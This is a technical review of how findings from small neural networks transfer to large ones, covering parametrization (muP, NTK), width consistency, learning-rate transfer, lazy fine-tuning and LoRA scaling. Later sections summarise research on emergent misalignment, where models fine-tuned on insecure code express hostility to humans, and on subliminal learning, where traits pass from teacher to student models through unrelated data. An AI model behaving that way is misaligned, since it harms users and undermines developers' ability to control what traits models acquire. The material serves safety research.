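The order in which a small model learns things is probably a better guide to a large run than the timing or sharpness of its stages. In the two-weight model above, the data determined the order, while the starting scale determined whether there was a plateau. Even the order may not carry over if the large model is trained with a different optimizer, since a simplified version of Muon learns strong and weak components of the data at the same speed in linear networks.

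A long delay between memorizing and generalizing is less likely to carry over to large language models. It requires a training set that the network can fit without generalizing, but these models see much of their text only once or a few times. Weight decay also acts early. In gradient descent, the slow phase that Boursier and colleagues describe begins after about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate. With the values Kosson and colleagues used in one run, that is 1/(0.004 × 0.1) = 2,500 steps. A language model is still fitting its data then, so the slow phase would overlap with the fitting phase. Delays remain possible for narrow abilities that depend on a few examples repeated many times.

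*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) treats width, learning rate and starting variance as controls that select a training regime. A developmental study could do the same by repeating its small run at several output scales and decay coefficients. A stage that appears across these settings is more likely to come from the task than from the regime, and agreement between training curves at several widths would be further evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends tracking hidden quantities such as the change in the kernel, then testing the explanation by intervention. Researchers should also repeat LLC estimates at several values of γ, because a peak that appears at only one value may come from the sampler.

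## Can a small network stand in for a large one?

Large models are expensive to train and hard to analyze, so researchers mostly study small ones. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), examining attention heads one at a time, as researchers have done in small models, becomes infeasible in large ones. A finding from a small model is useful for understanding a large one only if both learned in a similar way, which depends partly on the parametrization.

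Under the NTK parametrization, features move less as a network widens, only about a quarter as much at GPT-3's width of 12,288 as at width 768. A difference between a small network and a large one could therefore come from size itself or from the reduced feature learning. SP has the same problem if its learning rate shrinks in inverse proportion to the width, which *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) describes as necessary to keep wide networks stable. At the higher rates that Haas and colleagues studied, mainly the first layer stops learning. muP is designed to keep the amount of feature learning the same at every width, so that comparing widths tests only the effect of size. Kosson and colleagues found that muP's learning-rate rule does this only early in training, and that independent weight decay then keeps features changing at the same rate across widths.

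### How closely muP networks agree

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained families of muP networks that differed only in width. Since nobody can train an infinitely wide network, they used the widest one in each family as a substitute. The width at which the loss curves came together depended on the task:

| Task | Network | Width needed | Length of training |
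|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million generated images) | ResNet-18 | 128 | One pass |
| ImageNet (about a million photographs) | ResNet-18 | About 512 | Four passes, with heavily altered copies of the images |
| Wikitext-103 (encyclopedia articles) | Four-layer transformer | About 4,000 | One pass |

Besides having similar losses, sufficiently wide networks gave nearly the same score to the correct answer on individual test images and masked words. Vyas and colleagues also compared preactivations, the inputs that neurons receive before applying their nonlinearity. In the last block of the CIFAR-5m networks, these followed a bell curve before training and a different distribution afterward, which was almost the same at every width. A lazy network would have kept the bell curve, so the shared distribution was learned. Feature kernels and attention matrices also approached those of the widest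 network as width increased.

The effect of width depended on the parametrization. In a test on CIFAR-10, Vyas and colleagues set up muP and NTK networks to be identical at width 128. Wider NTK networks trained more slowly and their kernels fitted the task less well, while wider muP networks trained slightly faster. SP transformers on Wikitext-103 showed no steady trend with width, but that comparison puts SP at a disadvantage because the learning rate was too high for the widest models.

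Two networks can have the same feature kernel but different neurons, because rotating all the activation vectors leaves their inner products, and therefore the kernel, unchanged. A linear probe with an ordinary squared penalty depends on the activations only through these inner products, so it should perform equally well on both networks. An SAE should also learn equivalent latents, because rotating the activations rotates its dictionary. Results from probes and SAEs are therefore more likely to carry over from a small network to a large one than claims about particular neurons.

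Weak features are an exception, because similarity scores can miss them. Vyas and colleagues used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 for kernels that match up to scale. Suppose a large network has ten uncorrelated features of equal variance and an eleventh with a tenth of that variance. A small network with only the first ten would still have a CKA of 0.9995 with the large one. Width itself can also affect such scores. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Gröger and colleagues in which global similarity rose with model size, but the trend largely disappeared after they corrected for width and the choice of layers. Agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbors still rose with model size after these corrections.

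### Where the agreement breaks down

On ImageNet and in language modeling, the narrower networks kept up with the wider ones at first and then fell behind. The wider the network, the later it fell behind. A small model may therefore be a reasonable substitute for an early checkpoint of a large model but a poor one for the finished model.

Vyas and colleagues identify two causes. One is variance, because a finite network's output depends on its random starting weights. The other is what they call the bias of narrower width, an error that remains after averaging over many starts. For example, suppose an infinitely wide network outputs 1 on some input, while narrow networks output 0.7 on average with a standard deviation of 0.2. If someone averages E of them, the expected squared difference from the wide network is

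0.3² + 0.2²/E.

The sum is 0.13 for one network, 0.10 for an average of four and 0.0904 for an average of a hundred. Averaging more networks shrinks the second term toward zero but leaves the first at 0.09.

In the experiments, bias was much larger than variance at narrow widths and increased on harder tasks. A single wide network beat an ensemble of narrow ones. Likewise, repeating an interpretability study with several random seeds can expose findings that depend on chance, but not those that depend on the models being small, because every seed has the same bias.

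The bias seems to arise because narrow networks have features that suit the task less well. Vyas and colleagues averaged the empirical NTKs of lazy three-layer networks learning a quadratic function. The eigenvalues were about the same at every width, but in narrow networks more of the target lay along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, and a network learns those parts of the target slowly. The final kernels of the CIFAR-5m networks showed a similar pattern.

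Researchers can't correct for this with one general formula. On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, the gap between the training loss and its limit shrank as a power of the width, but the exponent depended on the task and differed clearly from the −1 that expansions around the infinite-width muP limit predict. Anyone who extrapolates a measurement from small models would have to fit the exponent for that task.

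Networks of different widths also agree less reliably when they see the same data many times, as in most studies of grokking. When Vyas and colleagues trained repeatedly on 200,000 images, the test losses converged at the largest widths, but the training losses still differed. On a smaller set in which half the labels were noisy, some ensembles of narrow networks beat ensembles of wider ones.

### When larger models also train for longer

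Vyas and colleagues caution that they held training time fixed as the networks widened, whereas developers usually train larger models on more data. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, increased model size and training data together. They trained muP transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict pixels or chess moves, and gave each model the amount of data that made best use of its compute. They then subtracted the estimated lowest possible loss from each loss curve and divided the result by its final value. After this adjustment, the curves for all model sizes matched almost exactly.

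In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same in language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They used CompleteP and kept three things fixed across sizes: the number of tokens per parameter, the shape of the learning-rate schedule, and the fraction of training over which weight decay averages past updates.

These results show that a small run can predict the course of a large one, but not that the two learn the same features. Qiu and colleagues explain the match with a common formula for the loss after t tokens in a model with p parameters:

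L = L₀ + t^(−a) + p^(−b).

Compute-optimal training keeps the last two terms in a fixed ratio r = b/a at the end of training. After a fraction x of the run, the rescaled loss is then

(r · x^(−a) + 1) / (r + 1).

The model size p cancels out, so the curves match whenever losses follow this formula, regardless of which features lowered the losses. A mismatch is more informative. For example, replacing muP with a constant learning rate across widths separated the curves of fully connected networks, even at small sizes where the final losses were virtually identical.

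There is also direct evidence that large models learn from signals that small ones do not use. *Spectral Reach* (Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues, 2026) measures which eigenvectors of the empirical NTK are currently lowering the loss. Its score divides each eigenvalue by the sum of all of them, then averages the results, weighting each by how much of the loss gradient lies along its eigenvector. With two eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.9 if the gradient lies along the strong eigenvector and 0.1 if it lies along the weak one.

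In Llama-style models with 1.2 to 134 million parameters, the score fell during training and reached lower values in larger models. Under SP, changing the width also changes the amount of feature learning, so either could have caused this. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore trained image transformers under muP, with widths from 96 to 384, and the larger ones still reached lower scores. muP removes the difference in regime between small and large models, but a large model can still learn weaker patterns than a small one can. If a dangerous ability depends on such patterns, it may not appear in a small model.

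### Do attention heads keep their roles?

A transformer can become wider through larger attention heads or through more of them. Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024), in *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, show that the two lead to different limits. Under muP, which divides attention scores by the dimension per head, N, the scores start with a size of about 1/√N, or 0.25 for N = 16 and 0.09 for N = 128. The random differences between heads fade as N grows. Bordelon and colleagues show mathematically that, in the limit, all heads in a layer follow the same dynamics under stochastic gradient descent, so the layer computes what a single head could.

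In image transformers with 16 heads per layer, trained for 2,500 steps on CIFAR-5M, attention scores were divided by N, the dimension per head. The variance of attention across heads then fell as 1/N², so doubling N reduced it to a quarter. The variance did not fall when the scores were divided by √N, as is usual. Dividing by √N has no stable limit for stochastic gradient descent as N goes to infinity, but it worked well at practical sizes. In language models trained with Adam on web text, enlarging the heads lowered the loss much more with division by √N than with division by N.

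The feature kernels of the residual stream were nearly identical under both scalings, apart from a slight difference at large N. Two models can therefore match on the kind of measure Vyas and colleagues used even if one has more varied heads.

When researchers instead widen a model by adding heads of a fixed size, each head develops independently in the limit of many heads, and the heads in a layer follow a stable distribution. A small and a large model then share the mix of heads, not any particular head. Suppose 3% of the heads in this distribution copy earlier text. A layer with 8 heads would have a 22% chance of containing at least one such head, while a layer with 128 heads would have a 98% chance and contain about four on average. A researcher might find no copying head in the small model, or find one and wrongly expect a single counterpart in the large model.

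Both limits make it harder to identify what each head does by removing one at a time. If 16 heads do the same thing, or four share a task, removing one may have little effect because the others still do the work. The head may then look unimportant even though its function is essential. Testing groups of heads with similar attention patterns would be safer.

Bordelon and colleagues point out that large models in practice are not generally close to these limits, and their theory covers stochastic gradient descent with a fixed number of steps. Developers also tend to add heads instead of enlarging them. Haas and colleagues scaled their language models from 8 to 128 heads per layer, keeping each head at 32 dimensions. In the models Bergsma and colleagues trained, the width more than tripled while the head dimension only doubled, from 64 to 128. Identical heads are therefore probably not a major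 problem in today's models. But Vyas and colleagues enlarged a fixed number of heads, which makes heads more alike under muP, so the agreement they found between attention matrices may not extend to models that grow by adding heads.

### What learning-rate transfer shows

Hyperparameter transfer can look like evidence that small and large muP networks learn the same things. Hayou (2026), in *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, gives what he describes as the first proof that the best learning rate converges to a nonzero constant as width grows. It covers deep linear networks with squared error and gradient descent, in which only the middle layers train. After one step, the best rate converges to

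η = (m/L) · yᵀKy / ‖Ky‖²,

where m is the number of training examples, L the number of trained layers, y the vector of labels, and K the matrix of inner products between inputs, divided by the input dimension. With a single example and K = 1, this gives η = 1/L. In a very wide muP network the output starts near zero and one step moves it to ηLy, so this rate reaches the label exactly.

Hayou proves that the convergence also holds for any fixed number of steps, provided that the limiting loss has a single best learning rate. As width increases, the best rate shrinks toward zero under SP and grows without bound under the NTK parametrization. Experiments with ReLU networks and with Adam also showed transfer under muP, but the proof does not cover either case.

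The result covers only the best learning rate. The formula depends on the data and the number of layers but not on what the hidden neurons represent, so two networks could have the same best rate and solve the task with different circuits. Hayou also found that the range of nearly optimal rates widened as training continued, which makes a shared rate even weaker evidence that two networks learn in similar ways.

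*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) offers an explanation for why transfer works so well in practice. The paper splits each layer's updates into directions and ranks them by how much they change the loss. In Llama-style transformers trained with Adam under muP, the top 60 directions accounted for most of the improvement and contributed nearly the same amount at every width. The remaining directions contributed more in wider networks but had little effect on the best learning rate. The rate transfers because it depends mainly on what small and large networks share, so successful transfer is little evidence of what only the large network learns.

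Networks of different widths differed mostly on hard examples. In two-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate was almost the same at every width for the easiest quarter of the images, but it shifted with width for the hardest 5%. The set of hard images also varied more across widths than the set of easy ones. Safety researchers often look for rare behavior, which may resemble the hard examples more than the easy ones.

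Learning rate transfer was less stable with Muon. Only about the top ten directions behaved the same across widths, and the learning rate that was best at width 128 did noticeably worse in wide models than their own best rate. In a second test on GPT-2-style models, the transferred rate was nearly optimal only because the loss barely depended on the rate. Small models may therefore be less reliable substitutes for the large open models trained with Muon. A network can also be too small for muP's rules to hold well. Gupta and colleagues found that coordinate checks settled only above a certain width, most visibly with the LAMB optimizer.

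### Comparing circuits directly

The most relevant evidence comes from studies that look for the same circuit in models of different sizes. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) uses circuits in small models to predict those in larger ones, across two model families and six tasks. The predicted circuits often reproduced the larger model's behavior well, sometimes better than circuits that a standard method found directly in the larger model. The predictions were worse for harder pairs of models.

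Some circuits change abruptly with size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three types of circuit across the Pythia and Qwen2.5 language models. In Qwen2.5, the fact-recall circuit collapsed to a single bottleneck above a critical size, which someone extrapolating from smaller Qwen models would have missed. Attention design mattered more than parameter count. Circuits were more concentrated in models with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, than in models of similar size without it. A small model with the same attention design as the large one may therefore be a better substitute than a bigger model with a different design.

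Very small models may be the least representative of large ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares late-layer representations in 23 models from five families, using coordinates based on the models' derivatives. Similarity between families rose with model size, but most of the rise occurred below about a billion parameters. This suggests that a billion-parameter model is a safer substitute for a large one than a hundred-million-parameter model is, although average similarity can hide differences in individual circuits.

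Comparisons of published models can't isolate the effect of parametrization, because depth, width and learning rate usually change together. A direct test would be to train one family of models under muP and another under standard parametrization (SP), on the same data, at several widths and with a fixed head dimension, and then trace the same circuits in both. If a circuit persisted across widths under muP but faded under SP, the training regime probably caused the fading. If it changed in both families, size would be the more likely cause.

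## Is fine-tuning lazy?

A model that learned its features in the rich regime may still behave lazily during fine-tuning, because its weights hardly move. For example, at a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, weight decay removes only about 0.15% of the starting weights over 750 steps. The pretraining settings of Kosson and colleagues would remove more than 98% over 10,000 steps. A linear approximation is therefore more plausible around pretrained weights than around random ones. If the approximation holds, the pretrained model's gradients largely determine what fine-tuning can do, and a researcher could compute them before fine-tuning.

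### When the kernel view applies

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) defines kernel behavior by two properties, linearization and fixed features. Linearization means that each step changes the output by about as much as the gradient predicts. Fixed features means that this gradient stays close to its value before fine-tuning. When both hold, the pretrained model's NTK describes the whole fine-tuning run.

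"A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" proves that fine-tuning is lazy at infinite width if the pretrained model can already solve the task when given a suitable prompt. Lazy here means that the model's output changes almost linearly with its weights and that its gradients stay nearly fixed. A training step on x′ changes the output on x by −ηℓ′K(x, x′), where η is the learning rate, ℓ′ is the loss derivative and K is the kernel. If the model's answer is nearly right, ℓ′ is close to zero and the weights need to move very little. To classify film reviews, for example, an experimenter can append "It was" and a blank, then compare the model's scores for "great" and "terrible", because pretraining has already taught the model to fill in blanks. If the experimenter attaches a new output layer with random weights instead, ℓ′ starts out large at any width and the proof no longer applies.

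Yang and Hu's proof that pretraining is useless in the NTK limit does not contradict this, because it assumes that pretraining was lazy too.

Malladi and colleagues tested the theory on RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in masked words, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. Kernel regression came close to fine-tuning on 12 tasks, and fine-tuning consistently showed kernel behavior on eight. With 16 examples per class, kernel regression scored 88.3% on film reviews and fine-tuning scored 89.0%. On sorting questions by type, where the prompt was only a colon, the scores were 56.0% and 80.3%.

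Malladi and colleagues used loose criteria. They counted a run as linear if the linearized model achieved at least half the improvement from fine-tuning. They counted features as fixed if the relative distance between the kernels before and after fine-tuning was below 2, so a kernel that doubled in size would pass. They chose these thresholds by hand and advise readers to look at the underlying numbers.

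Laziness also depended on the learning rate. The kernel could classify news articles by topic, but fine-tuning with Adam at the best learning rate did not show kernel behavior. Malladi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning at a very small rate would have solved the task lazily, but that the best rate was large enough to cause more complex dynamics.

Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, drop the assumption that the pretrained model can already do the task. They prove that for transformers of width n, trained on regression with a learning rate of order 1/n, the error of the linear approximation shrinks roughly as 1/√n. However, their networks start pretraining from SP-like random weights, and SP with a learning rate of 1/n is lazy even without pretraining, so it is unclear whether the theorem covers models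 whose pretraining was rich.

### What recent measurements show

In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the kernel in much larger models. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA to judge the sentiment of financial text. The cosine similarity between the starting kernel and later ones, treating each matrix as one long vector, stayed above 0.99, although the kernel's size changed.

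A stable kernel direction is a weaker condition than a fixed kernel, because the kernel can still grow or shrink. If only its size changes, the outputs follow the same path as they would under a fixed kernel, but faster or slower. A researcher could then predict the path from the starting kernel, but not how far along it the model will be after 500 steps.

A cosine of 0.99 also allows some change in direction. Wang and colleagues prove that if the cosine is at least 1 − ε, the training dynamics match those of the starting kernel with time rescaled, to within a relative error of √(2ε)/(1 − ε). For a cosine of 0.99, this bound is about 14%, and such errors could accumulate over many steps.

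The changes could also be concentrated in the features a safety researcher cares about. Suppose a kernel has one eigenvalue of 10 and 25 eigenvalues of 0.2. Its squared size is 100 + 25 × 0.04 = 101. If fine-tuning replaced all 25 weak directions with new ones, the cosine between the old and new kernels would still be 100/101, or 0.990. Real kernels can be this lopsided. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, computed kernels for single token positions in three language models and divided the sum of each kernel's eigenvalues by the largest one. This ratio was between 1.5 and 5.2, compared with 1.5 for the kernel in this example.

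The starting kernel is still useful in practice. Wang and colleagues used it to choose general training examples to add to a small specialized data set. This raised Llama's average score by 8.7 points, compared with 0.8 points from the specialized data alone. Adding randomly chosen examples also helped, but less.

Kowsher and Chen also checked for laziness in Llama-3-8B. The mean weight drift during fine-tuning stayed below 0.011 in every group of parameters, which they take as confirmation of the kernel regime. This result is compatible with lazy fine-tuning but does not establish it, because they measured the weights rather than the kernel. Even if 0.011 is a relative change, a small change in the weights can have a large effect when it is concentrated in one direction. For a matrix with random entries and width 4,096, as in Llama-3-8B, a rank-one update with 1.1% of the matrix's Frobenius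 norm could change the output by up to 0.011 × √4,096, or about 70%, on an input aligned with the update.

An experimenter can also make fine-tuning lazy on purpose. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ₀ is the pretrained weights. Assuming squared error and a smooth network, they prove that the distance from θ₀ after training time t is at most a constant times (1 − e^(−λt))/λ. Without the penalty this factor is t, so at t = 100, setting λ = 0.1 reduces it from 100 to about 10. They also bound the gap between the fine-tuned model and its linearization, but that bound keeps growing with t. Too strong a penalty makes the model worse at the new task. The theorems show how to keep fine-tuning close to linear, but they don't establish that ordinary fine-tuning is close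 to linear.

A more direct check would be to halve the total weight change after training. In a lazy model, this should halve the change in every logit. Researchers could run it on any model whose weights are available from before and after fine-tuning, without computing a kernel.

### LoRA as a parametrization

LoRA is a method of fine-tuning that freezes the pretrained matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices:

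W = W₀ + (α/r) BA.

For a matrix with n inputs and n outputs, A turns the input into r numbers and B turns these into n outputs. The rank r limits how many directions the update can use, and α is a constant the user picks. A usually starts random and B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first.

Going from rank 8 to rank 64 with α fixed cuts the multiplier α/r eightfold. To see what this does to the step size, write G for the gradient that full fine-tuning would use for W. At the start, A has zero gradient because B is zero, and a plain gradient step on B changes W by

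ΔW = −η (α/r)² G AᵀA.

On average, AᵀA is proportional to r times the identity matrix. The step is therefore the full fine-tuning step multiplied by a factor proportional to α²/r, so with α fixed it is eight times smaller at rank 64 than at rank 8. A rank sweep that uses α/r scaling and plain gradient descent therefore changes both capacity and step size.

With Adam the result is different, because each step changes every entry of B by about η. The r changes add up, so the layer's output changes by about (α/r) · r · η = αη at any rank. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, derive how the best learning rate should vary with rank, using a simplified version of Adam. The table shows the effect of going from rank 8 to rank 64 with α fixed:

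| Multiplier | Step size, gradient descent | Step size, Adam | Best learning rate, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| α/r | 8 times smaller | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| α/√r | Unchanged | 2.8 times larger | 1.7 times lower |
| α | 8 times larger | 8 times larger | 2.8 times lower |

In experiments on language and image models, Chen and colleagues found that the best learning rate under 1/r scaling usually varied by no more than a factor of two across ranks. With a constant multiplier, the best rate fell as the rank rose. Neither these results nor the table supports a general rule that steps are smaller at higher ranks.

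*A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA* (Kalajdzievski, 2023) introduced the α/√r rule, called rsLoRA. Kalajdzievski fine-tuned Llama 2 at ranks from 4 to 2,048 with AdamW and a fixed learning rate. Under α/r, all ranks reached a similar loss and the gradients shrank as the rank rose. Under α/√r, higher ranks did better. Rank 4 did not match the high-rank results even with a higher learning rate, so capacity mattered as well as step size. The experiment does not show whether α/r would still waste high ranks at a better learning rate. Chen and colleagues found that the best learning rates for α/r were much higher than those for a constant multiplier. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) argues for raising α instead of the learning rate, and proposes α = 256√r, which at rank 8 is about 90 times the common choice α = r.

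Raising α while lowering the learning rate also acts much like the output multiplier in the two-layer network. B can stay smaller for the same change in W, and A moves less because the learning rate is lower. The adapter then keeps most of A's random directions and mainly learns how to use them. It is lazy in its own weights, but the model's features can still change a lot if W changes enough.

A single learning rate also makes it hard for both matrices to learn well. Under Adam, a change in A adds up over n inputs and a change in B over only r, so A needs a much lower rate than B. LoRA+, an earlier method cited by Chen and colleagues, therefore gives B the higher rate. Chen and colleagues find that with equal rates, B does most of the learning and A's contribution fades as the rank grows. Starting A at zero and B at random reverses this. With a constant multiplier, that version also had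 nearly the same best learning rate as full fine-tuning in most of their models, which would make it a good choice for comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning. *LoRA-Muon* (2026) changes the optimizer instead, and its best learning rate matched that of ordinary training at every rank from 2 to 32, although only in very small models.

### Emergent misalignment

These settings matter for research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. In the original example, researchers trained models to write insecure code without saying it was insecure, and the models then expressed hostility to humans in some of their answers to ordinary questions.

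Studies of the effect use very different multipliers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) compares rank 1 with rank 32 but also lowers α from 256 to 64 and halves the learning rate. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) and Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, both use rank 32, α = 64 and rsLoRA, but their learning rates differ tenfold:

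| Study | Rank | α | Multiplier | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An Emergent Mirage*, single adapter | 1 | 256 | 256 | 0.00002 |
| *An Emergent Mirage*, all adapters | 32 | 64 | 2 if it uses α/r | 0.00001 |
| Drake and Eberstadt | 32 | 64 | 11.3 | 0.00001 |
| *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* | 32 | 64 | 11.3 | 0.0001 |

Two such setups could differ in misalignment because the adapters trained further in one than in the other. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that this matters in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They used only LoRA to fine-tune two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and the smaller Phi-4 on insecure code, bad advice and chemistry answers. In most cases, each halving of the training loss added a roughly constant amount of misalignment.

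They then trained one Qwen model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that fitted the data equally well but stayed better aligned. They recorded the largest alignment advantage of any run over another run with a higher loss. This was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on 24 questions, but about 2 to 5 on sets of 200 or more, so the large gaps were probably noise. At equal loss, the schedule made little difference to alignment. They did not vary rank or α, or measure how lazy the runs were, so the experiment does not show that the regime is irrelevant.

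Drake and Eberstadt compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using the same data and number of steps. The table gives the share of all answers that were coherent and misaligned:

| Training data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Secure code | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The code results pool four random seeds, and LoRA did not cause misalignment in one of them. The medical results come from one seed. The gap between the two methods on insecure code remained when both used the same software and learning rate. LoRA's better fit to the data does not fully explain the gap. Full fine-tuning usually ended at a higher loss than LoRA, but even a full fine-tuning run that matched LoRA's loss showed misalignment close to the control level.

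The kernel theory predicts no such gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues prove that if full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent is lazy, LoRA with a large enough rank has nearly the same kernel and learns nearly the same function. The gap on insecure code suggests that at least one of the two methods was not lazy, unless rank 32 was too low or the optimizer caused the gap.

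Rank also mattered within LoRA, where misalignment from insecure code fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, even though the rank-64 adapters reached a lower training loss. This goes against the pattern Zhang and colleagues found, so training loss alone cannot predict misalignment across ranks. With α/√r scaling and Adam, higher ranks also take larger steps at the same learning rate. Drake and Eberstadt repeated ranks 1 and 64 at two other learning rates. Rank 1 still caused more misalignment whenever both adapters learned the task. But every rank-64 adapter reached a lower loss than every rank-1 adapter, so Drake and Eberstadt attribute the trend to rank and amount of training together. The sweep used one seed per rank, and models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed no such trend.

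They propose that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding separately, so it strengthens a "misaligned persona" direction that already exists in the model. In support of this, LoRA's weight updates on insecure code lay along that direction 3.7 times as much as expected by chance, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. But when they built a persona direction from independent data, the updates were no longer concentrated along it.

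Penalizing distance from the starting weights, as Rahimi Afzal and colleagues do, tests whether full fine-tuning avoided misalignment because it moved the weights too far. Misalignment stayed between 0.1% and 1.1% at every penalty strength. Keeping full fine-tuning closer to its starting point did not make it behave like LoRA, so the number of directions in the update may matter more than its size.

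### Does lazier fine-tuning forget less?

In a lazy model, the kernel determines forgetting. If training on a new input x′ changes the output on x′ by 1, the output on an old input x changes by K(x, x′)/K(x′, x′). When this ratio is 0.5, the old output changes half as much as the new one, even if the weights barely move. Laziness makes forgetting easier to predict, but prevents it only where the kernel value between old and new inputs is small.

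Staying close to the starting weights seems to preserve older abilities but limit new learning. As Drake and Eberstadt raised the penalty in full fine-tuning, the share of coherent answers rose from 59% to 99% and the rate of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero, so the model that kept its general abilities best had not learned the new behavior. They also cite *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), in which low-rank LoRA typically gained less than full fine-tuning on code and mathematics but kept more of the model's earlier performance.

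Activations in Drake and Eberstadt's models show the same pattern. Training on code moved the instruction-tuned model back toward its base model. The angle of this movement was similar under both methods, but the total change was roughly twice as large under full fine-tuning. Some of this probably reflects a loss of chat formatting, since the training text did not use the model's chat format.

None of these results isolates the effect of laziness, because the models that forgot less had also learned less or been trained with a different method. A fairer test would be to train several models to the same accuracy on the new task, using different penalties, ranks and values of α, and compare how much they lose older abilities and how much their kernels change.

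## Do traits passed on through unrelated data depend on how the student is fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning can give a model a trait that never appears in its training data. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they told a language model (the teacher) to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model (the student) on the rest. The student picked up the preference for owls. The preference did not transfer when the teacher and student started from different models, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

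Developers often train models on text written by other models, so more serious traits could spread the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed on a skill this way in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a teacher to count letters, then fine-tuned a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when LoRA changed only the attention layers of both models. A harder skill, predicting the outputs of a small random network, transferred only when the student learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities instead of the tokens the teacher wrote. How much transfers therefore depends on the training method as well as the teacher.

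### Why imitation pulls a student toward its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights. Training moves the teacher by a small amount Δ, and the student then takes one small gradient step to imitate the teacher's outputs on any input, whether or not it is related to the trait. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) summarizes the result: this step either moves the student toward the teacher or is orthogonal to the teacher's movement.

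The proof is short for squared error. Write J for the gradients of the imitated outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, so a step with learning rate η moves the student by

δ = η JᵀJΔ, which gives δ·Δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A model with two weights shows why the sign is never negative. Let the trait be the output w₁ + 2w₂. The teacher raises it with a step of (0.1, 0.2), and the student imitates one unrelated output with η = 0.1:

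| Unrelated output | Inner product of its gradient with the trait's gradient | Teacher's change in the unrelated output | Student's change in the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3w₁ − w₂ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| w₁ − 3w₂ | −5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2w₁ − w₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The inner product between the gradients of the trait and the unrelated output enters twice, once when the teacher's training changes the unrelated output and once when the student's imitation changes the trait. If both models start from the same weights, the two inner products are equal, so multiplying them gives a square, which can't be negative. If the models start from different weights, their gradients differ, so the two inner products can have opposite signs and imitation can push the trait either way.

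### The kernel version

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to a toy experiment by Cloud and colleagues. The teacher is a small network trained to classify handwritten digits, with a few extra outputs that play no part in its training. A student with the same starting weights is trained only to match those extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it learns to classify digits much better than chance.

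Let M hold the inner products between the gradients of the class outputs on a digit and the gradients of the extra outputs on a noise image. It is an NTK between two kinds of output. If g is the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to its class outputs, one teacher step on the digit changes the extra outputs on the noise image by −η_T Mᵀg, where η_T is the teacher's learning rate. When the student imitates that change, its own class outputs on the digit change by

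Δz ≈ η η_T MMᵀ(−g).

The vector −g is the direction of change in the outputs that lowers the teacher's loss fastest. The matrix MMᵀ is positive semidefinite, because vᵀMMᵀv = ‖Mᵀv‖² ≥ 0 for any vector v. The student's outputs therefore never move against −g, even though the student sees no digits or labels. The rank of MMᵀ is at most the number of extra outputs, so having too few of them limits what can pass from teacher to student.

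The derivation assumes small weight changes in three places:

- The student's step is small enough for a first-order expansion to give the change in its outputs.
- The two models' weights are close enough for the gap between their extra outputs to be linear in the gap between their weights.
- The teacher has taken one step from the shared start, so both models have the same gradients.

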